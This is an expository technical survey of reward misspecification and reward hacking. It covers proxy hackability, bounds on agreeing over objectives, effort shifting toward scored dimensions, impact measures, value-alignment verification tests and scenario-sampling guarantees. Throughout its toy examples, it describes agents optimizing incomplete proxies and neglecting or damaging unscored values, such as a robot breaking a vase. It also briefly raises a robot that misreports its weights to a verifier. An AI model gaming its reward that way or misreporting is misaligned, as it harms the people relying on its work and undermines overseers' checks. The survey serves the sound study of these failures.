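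A proxy can be hackable without causing harm. In the table, a robot that fully optimizes the proxy takes the corridor, which is also the best policy under the true reward. It would do harm only if its training stopped early, at the coin toss or the shortcut. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it gives equal weight to policies with a low proxy value and a high true value and to policies with the reverse, although optimizing the proxy is unlikely to find the first kind.

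The result does count against the common hope that a reward function for a narrow task could safely stand in for everything people care about. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic isn't, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. Even the two-room proxy fails if the robot may act at random. Cleaning a rewarded room one day in ten then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the unrewarded room every day, even though it is worth less.

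### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Designers might respond by trying to list everything that matters. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that this would cost too much. In Nayebi's model, *N* agents, some human and some artificial, have to agree about *M* objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every state of a task. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, for each objective, their expected values differ by at most ε with high probability. For some choices of objectives and beliefs, they must exchange at least on the order of

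$$M\,N^{2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

Growth in proportion to *M* is manageable when *M* is modest. With one person, one AI system and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 27 bits per objective, ignoring the constant factor, so a thousand objectives would take a few kilobytes. The total becomes a serious problem if the number of objectives grows with the number of states. Thirty yes-or-no features describe over a billion states, and a separate objective for each would take almost 30 billion bits.

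Agents with limited computing power, who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, can do much worse. Nayebi constructs a case in which two agents disagree only about something very rare, and the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of states. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, that oversight should concentrate on the states that matter for safety, and that people should agree on a small list of values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites this barrier as a reason to build a corrigible agent from just five objectives.

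These are worst-case bounds, though. Each objective in the model has its own state space, so agreement about one need not help with the next. Real objectives overlap a great deal, and someone who has explained why a robot shouldn't break vases has explained most of why it shouldn't break windows. The theorem doesn't settle whether agreement on a long but well-structured list could take little effort. It also covers only the effort of including objectives, and a designer deciding how many to include needs to know what is lost by leaving one out.

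### Effort follows the score

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to derive that second cost from five axioms:

1. The quality of the agent's work has *N* dimensions, with *N* at least 2.
2. The evaluation covers only *K* of them, with *K* less than *N*.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a fixed total effort *B* to divide among the dimensions.
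5. Each tool adds a dimension, and so does some fixed share of the pairs of tools.

The main theorem needs only the first four. Effort *e*ᵢ produces quality *g*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ) in dimension *i*, with diminishing returns, and the designer values that quality at weight *w*ᵢ. Wang and Huang then assume that the agent behaves as if it maximized a similar sum with different weights:

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

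Here *r*ᵢ is the weight of dimension *i* in the score. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score drives the agent's behaviour, rather than the designer's aims, which the agent has partly absorbed.

At the best way to divide the effort, the last unit must bring the same weighted gain in every dimension, since otherwise moving it would help. The designer's ideal allocation and the agent's actual one therefore satisfy

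$$w_i\,g_i'(e_i^{\text{ideal}})=\mu \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde w_i\,g_i'(e_i^{*})=\mu^{*}\quad\text{for every } i,$$

where μ and μ\* are constants. The ratio of the agent's weight to the designer's is 1 − λ in every dimension outside the evaluation and higher in every dimension inside it. The agent therefore spends less than the ideal effort on whatever the evaluation omits.

Suppose the parcel robot divides ten units of planning effort between speed, which the designers score, and care, which they don't. The designers value both equally, so both true weights are 1, and speed also has weight 1 in the score. If quality is the square root of effort, the first-order conditions imply that the effort given to each is proportional to the square of its weight.

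| λ | Effort on speed | Effort on care | Total quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | none |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | 23% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 29% |

(The first and last rows are limiting cases, which the theorem excludes.)

Wang and Huang's proof assumes more than their axioms, which they present as ones that no alignment researcher should deny. The third axiom requires only that effort respond to the score, but the proof uses the whole formula for the weights, which already contains most of the conclusion. The formula rules out an agent that is penalized for bumping into chairs and learns to be careful around vases too. If training raised that agent's weights on speed and care in the same proportion, its allocation of effort would stay ideal. Training does sometimes spill over in this way. For example, mentions of goblins spread from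 ChatGPT's Nerdy setting to other responses, though this spillover was unwelcome. How much training spills over, and in which direction, is an empirical question that the axioms don't settle.

The model also treats the dimensions as separate, so effort on speed does nothing for care. Wang and Huang concede that in practice one kind of effort may improve several dimensions. This can remove the distortion, although they expect it only to weaken it. Suppose each unit of effort on speed also improves care half as much as a unit spent directly on care, because planning a quick route involves noticing where the furniture is. Then the designers' ideal is to put all ten units into speed, and the robot does so even though nobody scores care. A strict loss also requires the marginal return on effort in every dimension to be infinite at zero effort. Otherwise, the ideal plan may put nothing into the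 unscored dimension.

How much a score distorts an agent's work depends on which dimensions affect the score, and with what weights. One might object that a single reward model could judge all of an agent's work. Wang and Huang reply that one score is one number, so *K* is 1 and almost all of the quality is uncontrolled. But in their model, the designer's weighted sum of all *N* qualities is also a single number, and an agent that maximizes it chooses the ideal allocation. Real scores surely get some weights wrong, so some distortion is likely, but it doesn't follow just from the score being a single number.

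The fifth axiom also supports a claim about agents that use tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds a dimension, ten tools give 55 dimensions and a hundred give 5,050. A team that evaluates five dimensions per tool would cover 91 percent of them with ten tools and 10 percent with a hundred. The extra harm depends on how much the new dimensions matter. Wang and Huang report no measurements of this, but they propose giving the same model more tools to test whether its unscored qualities get worse.

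### An older result about employees

Wang and Huang acknowledge that their main theorem is a special case of a result from economics. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. They proved that employees shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. A year later, George Baker showed that pay based on an imperfect measure of performance systematically distorts effort. Wang and Huang base their own contribution on the fact that designers can inspect a reward model, whereas an employer can seldom inspect a person's incentives in the same way. Designers can therefore calculate how strongly each dimension affects the score, compare that with what they want, and predict before deployment which qualities will suffer.

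Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, also in effect treat the designer and the AI system as employer and employee, but reach a much worse outcome. The designer cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives the system a proxy based on fewer than *L*. Physical limits force trade-offs between the attributes. In their example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

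The robot with ten units of effort faces a limit of the same form if quality is the square root of effort, because the squares of the qualities then add up to the budget. The best recommender sets all four quantities to 5, for a total of 20. One that optimizes only revenue and engagement sets those two to 7.1 and the other two to 0. Its total is 14.1, a loss of 29 percent, the same as in the last row of the table.

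It stays that small because negative numbers have positive squares, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would leave less room for revenue and engagement. Under other limits, the robot can always gain a little more by pushing an omitted attribute further down. For example, suppose speed *s* and care *c* both start at 0 and must satisfy eˢ + eᶜ ≤ 2, and utility is *s* + *c*. The starting point already maximizes utility. A robot that maximizes speed alone will push care down as far as it can, bringing speed closer to its upper limit of about 0.69. Utility falls to about −9.3 if the floor for care is −10, and to about −99.3 if the floor is −100.

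Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing a proxy that omits an attribute and increases in the ones it includes can cause a loss of any size. This requires that the omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns in every attribute are typically enough for the second condition. Wang and Huang's model can't produce unlimited losses, because quality in it never drops below zero. Which model fits depends on what the designers left out, since people can live with even the clumsiest prose but may not be able to live with the collapse of a community.

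Naming every attribute that people care about doesn't guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the same framework to an agent that cares about all of these attributes, and finds conditions under which its proxy can still be catastrophic, because the agent can value them in the wrong way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that a short list can work well if it keeps changing. If the robot can hold all unmentioned attributes constant and people give it a new proxy at regular intervals, two attributes at a time are enough to reach the best possible state. In each round, people choose the attribute where a unit of resources currently adds most to utility and the one where it adds least, and the robot shifts resources from the second to the first. This is demanding for people, who have to know how much every attribute currently matters, including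 the ones they leave out of the proxy.

### Left out by chance, or left out where it pays

An omission does more damage once an optimizer can learn about it. Suppose a robot has time to clean 50 of 100 rooms, and an inspector checks 10. If the inspector picks the 10 at random after the robot has finished, the robot can't favour them, and on average 5 will be clean, the same proportion as in all 100. If the inspector checks the same 10 rooms every day and training rewards a high score, the robot will learn to clean those 10 and may spend the rest of its time polishing them, which would leave the other 90 dirty despite a perfect score.

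Wang and Huang's formula gives the same answer. Let the evaluator draw *K* of the *N* dimensions afresh each time, after the agent has done its work, and score them with their true weights. Each dimension then has an expected weight of *w*ᵢ*K*/*N* in the score, so the agent's effective weights are

$$\tilde w_i = w_i\left(\lambda\frac{K}{N}+1-\lambda\right).$$

These are proportional to the true weights, so the allocation is ideal even if *K* is 1. If the parcel robot's designers tossed a coin after each delivery to decide whether to score speed or care, the robot would put five units into each.

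A list drawn at random once and then used throughout training doesn't have this property, because the agent adapts to whatever the list leaves out, even if the draw was fair. A reward-model ensemble of any size has the same problem if all its members omit care. Fresh draws help only with measurable dimensions, and designers rarely leave dimensions out at random. In the recommender example, they include advertising revenue, which is easy to measure, and omit community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

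Even permanently omitting a function is harmless if the agent gains nothing by lowering it. The parcel robot breaks the vase because the shortcut saves a step. If the vase stood away from both routes, the designers could leave it out of the reward function and the robot would have no reason to go near it.

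## When a finite set of reward functions can stand for the whole class

Checking a guarantee for a short list of reward functions sometimes also establishes it for functions not on the list. This is easy when the guarantee concerns one fixed policy. But a guarantee about what an agent could still achieve can fail even for a simple average of two functions that passed the check.

### One policy under many reward functions

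Suppose the parcel robot's designers have chosen the corridor policy and want to know its value under three candidates for the true reward. The first gives 1 in both delivered states. The second gives 1 in Intact and −1 in Broken. The third gives 1 in Intact and −1 in the Corridor, perhaps because someone is working there. The robot's discounted visits are 1 to Start, 0.9 to the Corridor and 8.1 to Intact, so the policy's values under the three rewards are 8.1, 8.1 and 7.2.

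These three numbers also tell the designers something about every weighted average of the candidates. Let *R* be such an average, with weights λᵢ that are not negative and sum to one. A fixed policy's value is its visits multiplied by the rewards, so

$$V_R^{\pi}(s)=\sum_i \lambda_i V_{R_i}^{\pi}(s)\;\ge\;\min_i V_{R_i}^{\pi}(s).$$

The corridor is therefore worth at least 7.2 under all infinitely many functions in the convex hull of the three. Similarly, if one fixed policy beats another under every function on the list, it also does so under every mixture of them. Worst-case scoring over an ensemble of reward models relies on the same fact.

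The true reward still has to lie in or near the hull, because averaging the candidates can't add a consideration that none of them includes.

### An apple and a banana

Consider an agent that can collect an apple, a banana, both, or neither. The agent then shuts a gate, after which it can reach either fruit but not both. Rewards are not discounted, which keeps the numbers whole.

| Reward function | Attainable value before | Attainable value after |
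|---|---|---|
| 1 for the apple | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for the banana | 1 | 1 |
| ½ for each | 1 | ½ |
| 1 for each ("both") | 2 | 1 |

Designers who checked only the first two functions would find that the gate made no difference. The third function is halfway between those two, but the gate halves its attainable value. The fourth function is twice the third.

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, point out the property responsible. Each policy's value is linear in the reward, but attainable value is the maximum of many linear functions, which makes it convex:

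$$V^{*}_{\lambda R_1+(1-\lambda)R_2}(s)\;\le\;\lambda V^{*}_{R_1}(s)+(1-\lambda)V^{*}_{R_2}(s).$$

The right side of the inequality uses the best policy for each reward function separately, while the left side uses one policy for both. The inequality gives an upper bound on the attainable value of a mixture, but a safety guarantee needs a lower bound. Before the agent shuts the gate, one policy can collect both fruits, so the mixture reaches its upper bound. After the agent shuts it, any policy that gets the apple gives up the banana.

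An impact measure is meant to leave unchanged the attainable value of each function in a list called the auxiliary set. This set has the same weakness, which limits how far it can protect the correct goal in the way Turner hopes. The agent with the gate keeps two abilities in full but can no longer use them together.

### The shape of what an agent can reach

We can plot this example with apples on the horizontal axis and bananas on the vertical. Before the gate shuts, the possible outcomes are the four corners of a square, and the agent can reach any average outcome inside the square by choosing among the corners at random. After the gate shuts, the top right corner is no longer possible, and the average outcomes the agent can reach form a triangle.

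A reward function is a direction in this picture, and attainable value measures how far the agent can get in that direction. For a set *K* of reachable outcomes and a list of rewards **w**, mathematicians call this quantity the support function of *K*:

$$h_K(\mathbf w)=\max_{\mathbf x\in K}\ \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x .$$

Each policy in an MDP produces a list of discounted visits from the current state, and *K* is the set of all such lists. If the rewards depend only on certain features, the lists contain discounted features instead. *K* is convex because a policy that picks at random between two others produces an average of their lists. Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) study this set in *Successor Feature Sets*. In one of their examples, a three-by-three grid with two features, the set at one state has five corners, and each corner belongs to a policy that is optimal under a different reward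 function.

Each attainable value confines *K* to one side of a line, or of a flat surface in higher dimensions. The values for all reward functions together determine the convex hull of *K* exactly, but a finite list determines only an outer polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains *K* and may be larger. For example, the "apple" and "banana" functions confine the agent to at most one of each fruit. Suppose we add two more functions, one for each fruit, that give −1 for taking it. Their attainable value is 0 because the agent can always leave the fruit alone. The four values confine *K* to the unit square, both before and after the gate shuts. Shutting the gate removes half the area of the agent's reachable set but changes none of these values. It does change the attainable value of "both", which makes "both" a witness, a function that reveals the harm. Adding "both" to the list cuts the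 missing corner off the square.

An outer polytope can only overstate what the agent can do. Policies give the opposite bound. Finding the attainable value of "apple" also produces a policy that gets the apple, and the convex hull of the outcomes of such policies lies inside *K*. After the gate shuts, the apple policy still earns 1 under "both". Before it shut, "both" was worth at most 2, because the agent could get at most one apple and one banana. So the loss under "both" is at most 1, and the designers can work this out without solving a planning problem for "both". For any unlisted function, the harm is at most the outer bound before the gate shuts minus the inner bound afterward. In this example that limit equals the full loss, so it gives little reassurance.

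### How long the list has to be

A round set is the hard case for flat-sided approximation. Let *K* be a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions, and suppose that we want the outer polytope to overstate attainable value by at most ε in every direction. Each listed function contributes one flat face that touches the ball. To stop anyone from getting further than 1 + ε in some other direction, at least one face must point almost the same way, with the cosine of the angle between the two directions no smaller than 1/(1 + ε). Each listed function therefore serves only a small cap of directions around itself, and the caps have to cover the whole sphere. A cap this small covers at most a share ½(2ε)^((*d*−1)/2) of the sphere, so the number of functions *N* must satisfy

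$$N\;\ge\;2\left(\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-1)/2}.$$

With ε = 0.1, this is at least 5 functions in two dimensions, about 2,800 in ten, and 8.7 million in twenty. The dimension is the number of features that rewards can depend on, or the number of states if rewards are unrestricted.

Brantley and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they approximated reachable sets from the inside. Their program kept only the furthest point in each of a fixed set of directions. When they measured the error in new, random directions, it levelled off above zero however long the computation ran. The remaining error was larger with more features or when the agent was less sure of its state, and smaller when the program stored more points.

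If the environment has finitely many states and actions, however, the reachable set is a polytope, because its corners come from deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many. A polytope has finitely many faces, so a finite list can include a reward function perpendicular to each one. With such a list, the outer polytope equals the reachable set.

This gives an exact test for harm, using the functions perpendicular to the faces of the set that the agent can reach after an action. If the action lowers the attainable value of none of these functions, the later set contains the earlier one, and no reward function has lost attainable value. For the agent with the gate, the later set is a triangle, so three functions are enough: −1 for the apple, −1 for the banana, and "both". The action fails the test because it lowers the attainable value of "both".

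The faces are hard to find. Someone who can list them already knows everything the agent will be able to reach after the action, which is what the designers wanted to learn from the list. Enumeration is also infeasible in general, since an environment with a hundred states and two actions in each has more than 10³⁰ deterministic policies.

### Policies that are best for something

Most of those policies may not matter. Regan and Boutilier call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one possible reward function. Comparing the nondominated policies is enough to find the attainable value of any function in the class.

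Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, describe the same fact in terms of reward functions. The space of possible reward functions divides into flat-sided regions, one for each nondominated policy, which is optimal throughout its region. Their algorithm starts in one region, finds its boundaries, crosses each of them, and repeats this until it finds no new policy. A list with one reward function from the interior of each region is sufficient, because the optimal policies for those functions include a best policy for every function in the class.

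Regan and Boutilier counted nondominated policies in randomly generated environments with 64 states, while varying the number of dimensions in which the reward could differ:

| Dimensions of reward | Nondominated policies (average) | Time to find them (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

When the reward instead stayed two-dimensional and the number of states rose from 4 to 64, the average count rose only from 3.5 to 11. The length of a sufficient list depends much more on how many ways the reward can vary than on the number of states. This is encouraging only for designers who can name a few features that capture everything that matters.

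Researchers mainly use these policies to find one that does tolerably well whatever the reward turns out to be. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) adopts the minimax regret criterion, which picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the possible reward functions 𝓡:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{R\in\mathcal R}\ \bigl[V_R^{*}(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s)\bigr].$$

For a fixed policy, the expression in brackets is a convex function of *R* minus a linear one, so it is convex. Therefore, if a policy is within *c* of optimal for each function on a list, it is within *c* of optimal for every mixture of them. Designers can use a short list to check that a policy is nearly optimal across the hull, but not to check that an action leaves everything attainable.

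Suppose the parcel robot's designers consider two reward functions: the one they wrote, which gives 1 for either delivery, and the one with −1 in Broken. The corridor loses 0.9 under the first and nothing under the second, so it loses at most 0.9 under any mixture of the two. The shortcut loses nothing under the first and 17.1 under the second. The minimax regret policy takes the shortcut one time in twenty, at random, which lowers the largest loss to 0.855. It accepts some broken vases because the first function, which doesn't penalize them, might be the right one. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), which also allows the environment's transitions to be uncertain, considers only deterministic policies that depend on the current state. Under that restriction, the robot always takes the corridor.

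Finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. Checking the corners of 𝓡 would be enough, but if the designers know each of 64 rewards only to within an interval, 𝓡 is a box with 2⁶⁴ corners.

Approximation works better than one would expect from these numbers. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, keep only some of the nondominated policies and compute how far this understates attainable value. Each retained policy outperforms the others in some region of reward space, and the largest error always occurs at a corner of one of these regions. Their algorithm checks the corners, adds the optimal policy for the one with the largest error, and repeats. In tests on small random environments, the error fell to well under 1 percent of its starting value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1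 percent after 2,000. If the remaining error is ε, the policy chosen using the retained set has a maximum regret within 2ε of the lowest possible.

Researchers who study agents that switch between tasks use much the same object, which they call a convex coverage set. It contains an optimal policy for every reward function that is a weighted sum of given features. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, note that the set's size often grows exponentially with the number of features. They instead store a few base policies and train a controller that combines them into many by changing the feature weights from one state to the next. They prove that this method needs no more base policies than the coverage set contains, and that the combined policies are still optimal for every weighted sum. In Minecart, a simulated mining task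 with three features, the method came close to optimal with two or three base policies.

The choice of class in this result matters for safety. Alegre and colleagues consider only nonnegative weights that sum to one, so no function in the class penalizes a feature unless the feature itself is defined with a minus sign. To account for the vase, a designer would have to supply a feature that goes down when the robot breaks it.

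### Reward functions close to the list

A list can also protect functions outside its hull if they are close enough to a function on it. Suppose that two reward functions never differ by more than δ in any state. The discounted visits of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), so switching from one function to the other changes the policy's value by at most δ/(1 − γ). If no policy's value moves by more than that, neither does the maximum over policies:

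$$\bigl|V^{*}_{R_1}(s)-V^{*}_{R_2}(s)\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{\max_{s'}|R_1(s')-R_2(s')|}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the true reward function is within δ of a listed one, an action that lowers the listed function's attainable value by at most *c* lowers the true function's by at most *c* + 2δ/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because the two attainable values can differ by up to δ/(1 − γ) both before and after the action.

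This again requires many functions. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and let γ be 0.9, so that attainable value never exceeds 10. To keep the extra term down to 1, a tenth of that maximum, the list needs a function within δ = 0.05 of every possible one. This takes ten values per state, or 10,000 functions for the parcel robot's four states and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred states. With γ = 0.99, the same δ gives an extra term of 10, because small differences in reward have longer to accumulate.

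Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related bound for an agent that has already learned some tasks and receives a new one. The reward for a task is a weighted sum of features, φ · **w**. For each policy, the agent stores the discounted features it expects to collect, called successor features, and multiplies them by the new weights to find out what the policy is worth in the new task. It then applies generalized policy improvement: in each state, it finds the action with the highest value under any of its old policies, takes it, and repeats the comparison in the next state. The resulting policy is at least as good as every old one. If the agent knows optimal policies for tasks **w**₁, …, **w**ₙ, its loss in a new task **w**, compared with optimal behaviour, is at most

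$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\lVert\mathbf w-\mathbf w_j\rVert+\varepsilon\Bigr),$$

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector and ε is the largest error in the stored values.

This bound has a factor of 2 because it concerns a policy that the agent follows, while the first bound compares two attainable values. The new task's attainable value may be higher than the old task's by δ/(1 − γ), and the old policy may also earn that much less under the new rewards. The proof uses only the nearest old task, so the bound does not reflect any gain from combining policies.

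Combining learned policies can help a great deal. Suppose that, while the gate is still open, an agent has learned to fetch the apple and to fetch the banana, and now receives the task "both". It follows its apple policy until it has the apple. The banana policy is then worth more, so the agent switches to it and collects both fruits with no loss. With γ = 0.9, the theorem allows a loss of 20 in this task, even though the maximum possible return is less than 2.

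Barreto and colleagues defined twelve target positions for a simulated robotic arm and trained the agent on four. As the agent learned to reach those, it also got better at reaching the other eight. The researchers suggest building a library of skills for an infinite set of tasks by covering the space of weights with balls centred on known tasks.

Such a library works because someone eventually gives the agent the new weights, as designers do when they correct a bad reward function. But the bound compares the agent only with the best policy still available in its current state, so even a large library can't undo the loss if the robot has already broken a vase.

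### Testing a robot's values with a few questions

In some problems, the tester knows the right reward function but not the robot's. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, study how few questions a person must ask to confirm that a robot's behaviour is optimal under the person's own reward function. They compare the problem to designing a driving test that works for any driver.

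Their exact test assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same *k* features and that the robot is rational, meaning that it acts optimally under its own weights **w**′. The tester first finds the optimal policy for the correct reward. For each state, the tester then compares an optimal action *a* with a suboptimal action *b*, assuming that the robot follows the optimal policy afterwards. If Φ(*s*, *a*) is the list of discounted features that results, the robot passes when

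$$\mathbf w'\cdot\bigl(\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)\bigr)>0\quad\text{for every such } s,\ a,\ b.$$

Because the future behaviour in each comparison is fixed, every condition is linear in **w**′ and divides the space of possible robots in two along a flat surface. Finitely many of these surfaces enclose a region in which every rational robot is aligned.

For the parcel robot, let the features count the steps in Intact and in Broken, with robot weights *w*_I and *w*_B and correct rewards of 1 and −1. Going down the corridor at once gives 8.1 discounted steps in Intact, and waiting a step first gives 7.29, so the first condition reduces to *w*_I > 0. The shortcut gives 9 discounted steps in Broken, so the second condition is 8.1*w*_I > 9*w*_B. The designers' original function, with both weights equal to 1, fails the second condition. A function with weights 1 and 0 passes, because a robot that optimizes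 it fully takes the corridor even though the function doesn't penalize broken vases. A function that gives zero to everything fails, as it should, because a robot optimizing it might do anything.

If the robot can report its reward in any state, the tester needs at most *k* reports to recover the weights. The tester can also use the robot's preferences between pairs of paths. In a small grid world with an island surrounded by water, the tester can verify any rational robot by asking only whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering and whether it prefers land to water. Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially constructed test environments are enough to establish approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and correct reward, if the tester can see the robot's whole policy in both.

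All of this depends on access to the robot's reward weights or preferences, or to its complete policy. If the tester can only watch the robot's actions, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that acts at random may choose differently the next time. The test would also fail if the robot misreported its weights or preferences, or if the tester's own reward function were wrong. Brown and colleagues tried replacing the tester's reward function with preferences between simulated drives. When a program with a known reward function supplied these preferences, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot where people supplied the preferences, the resulting test was 72 percent accurate.

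### Safety learned from people with different goals

Observing good behaviour can also provide a guarantee when nobody knows the reward functions behind it. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that observes *k* people who all act safely but want different things, such as drivers who take different routes but keep the same distance from other cars. Each safety rule limits the expected discounted total of some cost. The agent does not know the costs or the limits, but it knows a set of features, and each cost is a weighted sum of them.

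A fixed policy's expected cost is linear in its discounted features, just as its expected reward is. If all the demonstrations stay within the limits, then so does every policy whose features are a weighted average of theirs, which means they lie in the convex hull of the demonstrations' features. An agent that chooses only among these policies stays safe whatever new reward function it optimizes. The method averages feature totals, not steering angles. If one driver passed an obstacle on the left and another passed it on the right, the car may choose a side at random, but the guarantee doesn't cover driving down the middle.

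The parcel robot could learn to avoid breaking the vase in this way from one person who always uses the corridor and another who is content to wait at Start. Neither ever visits Broken, so no mixture of their visits includes it, and the shortcut lies outside the hull.

Lindner and colleagues prove that this safe set is as large as the evidence allows, because for any policy outside it, some rewards and safety rules fit all the demonstrations but make that policy unsafe. The method therefore also forbids harmless behaviour that nobody has demonstrated. They also show that inferring a single reward function from the demonstrations can't provide the same guarantee. Suppose a rule lets people use a risky road on at most half of all days, and the best safe policy is to toss a coin each day to decide whether to use it. Any reward function that makes the coin toss optimal makes it equally good to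 use the road every day, which breaks the rule.

A safe set learned from few demonstrations may leave out the best safe policy for a new reward function. The resulting loss eventually disappears as demonstrations are added, if they are optimal for reward functions that are weighted sums of the features and come from the same distribution as the new one. To bring the chance of any loss below 10 percent, the theorem requires about 460 demonstrations if the true safe set has ten corners and about 6,900 if it has a hundred. The number of corners typically grows exponentially with the number of features.

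Fewer features therefore make learning quicker, but they can remove the safety guarantee. If the parcel robot's only feature is the discounted number of steps since delivery, the corridor scores 8.1 and waiting scores 0, so the robot treats any behavior that scores in between as safe. Tossing a coin to choose between waiting and the shortcut scores 4.5, so the robot treats it as safe even though it breaks the vase half the time.

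## What a random sample of reward functions certifies

A list that represents a whole class of reward functions can need millions of members, and someone has to identify them. Random sampling avoids that work, but the guarantee covers only most of the class. How much it leaves out depends on the number of draws, the distribution they came from, and whether the designers also used them to choose the policy.

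### Robust optimization and its sampled substitute

Robust optimization, as Calafiore and Campi (2005) describe it in *Uncertain convex programs*, looks for a solution that satisfies every possible version of an uncertain constraint at once. Suppose the constraint depends on a reward function *R* from a class 𝓡. Let *J*(π) be what the designers want to maximize, such as the value of policy π under the function they wrote, and let *g*(π, *R*) be positive whenever π breaks some condition, such as not lowering the attainable value of *R*. The robust problem is

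$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\pi,R)\le 0\ \text{ for every } R\in\mathcal R .$$

The "for all" here is inner, and when 𝓡 is infinite there is usually no way to check every constraint. The scenario approach draws *N* functions independently from a distribution *Q* over 𝓡 and enforces the condition only for those. A policy's violation probability is the chance that a new function from *Q* breaks the condition:

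$$V(\pi)=Q\{R : g(\pi,R)>0\}.$$

A hand-picked list of four reward functions missed the harm of shutting a gate, which stops an agent from collecting both an apple and a banana. If a program instead draws the reward for each fruit uniformly between −1 and 1, shutting the gate lowers attainable value exactly when both rewards are positive, so the violation probability is 1/4. A sample of five such functions misses the harm 24 percent of the time, and a sample of thirty misses it about once in 5,600 tries.

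Random draws work well here because a quarter of all reward functions register the harm. If only one in a hundred did, five draws would miss it 95 percent of the time and thirty would miss it 74 percent of the time.

### A policy fixed beforehand

Designers usually don't know the violation probability. They know only that a policy met the condition for every function they sampled. If they settled on the policy before drawing the sample, they can reason backwards. A policy with a violation probability above ε passes a single test with probability below 1 − ε, and passes *N* independent tests with probability below (1 − ε)^*N*. Setting this equal to a small number β gives

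$$(1-\varepsilon)^N=\beta,\qquad \varepsilon = 1-\beta^{1/N}.$$

With β = 0.05, the designers can be 95 percent confident that the violation probability is at most ε. The bound ε is 95 percent for one sampled function, 45 percent for five, and 9.5 percent for thirty. Reducing it to 1 percent takes 299 functions.

The 95 percent means that a policy that fails for more than a fraction ε of reward functions would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a policy is bad, given that it passed, also depends on how common bad policies were before the test.

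The same reasoning works when the policy fails some of the tests. Shang and You (2019), in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, give an example with 100 tests and 10 failures. At 99.9999 percent confidence, the exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 30.45 percent on the violation probability, and a simpler formula gives 36.28 percent.

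### A policy chosen with the help of the sample

The formula fails if the designers use the sample to pick the policy. Suppose they test a hundred candidate policies on the same five draws, and each policy breaks the condition for half of all functions. Each candidate passes with probability 1/32, so about three pass on average. The designers then deploy a policy that passed every test but breaks the condition for half of all functions. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, warn of this mistake in published safety proofs, because a bound for one fixed choice does not automatically hold for a choice that depends on the data.

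With a finite list of *M* candidate policies, the chance that any policy with a violation probability above ε passes all *N* tests is at most *M*(1 − ε)^*N*. Certifying ε = 5 percent at 95 percent confidence takes 59 sampled reward functions for a single fixed policy and 328 for a policy chosen from a million candidates.

Most policy classes are infinite, since a policy can randomize. For these, the central result is a theorem that Campi and Garatti (2007) prove in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs*. It applies when the designers' choice consists of *d* real numbers and the problem is convex in those numbers for each fixed *R*. Let π_*N* be the best solution that satisfies all *N* sampled constraints, with some rule to break ties. Then

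$$\Pr\{V(\pi_N)>\varepsilon\}\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

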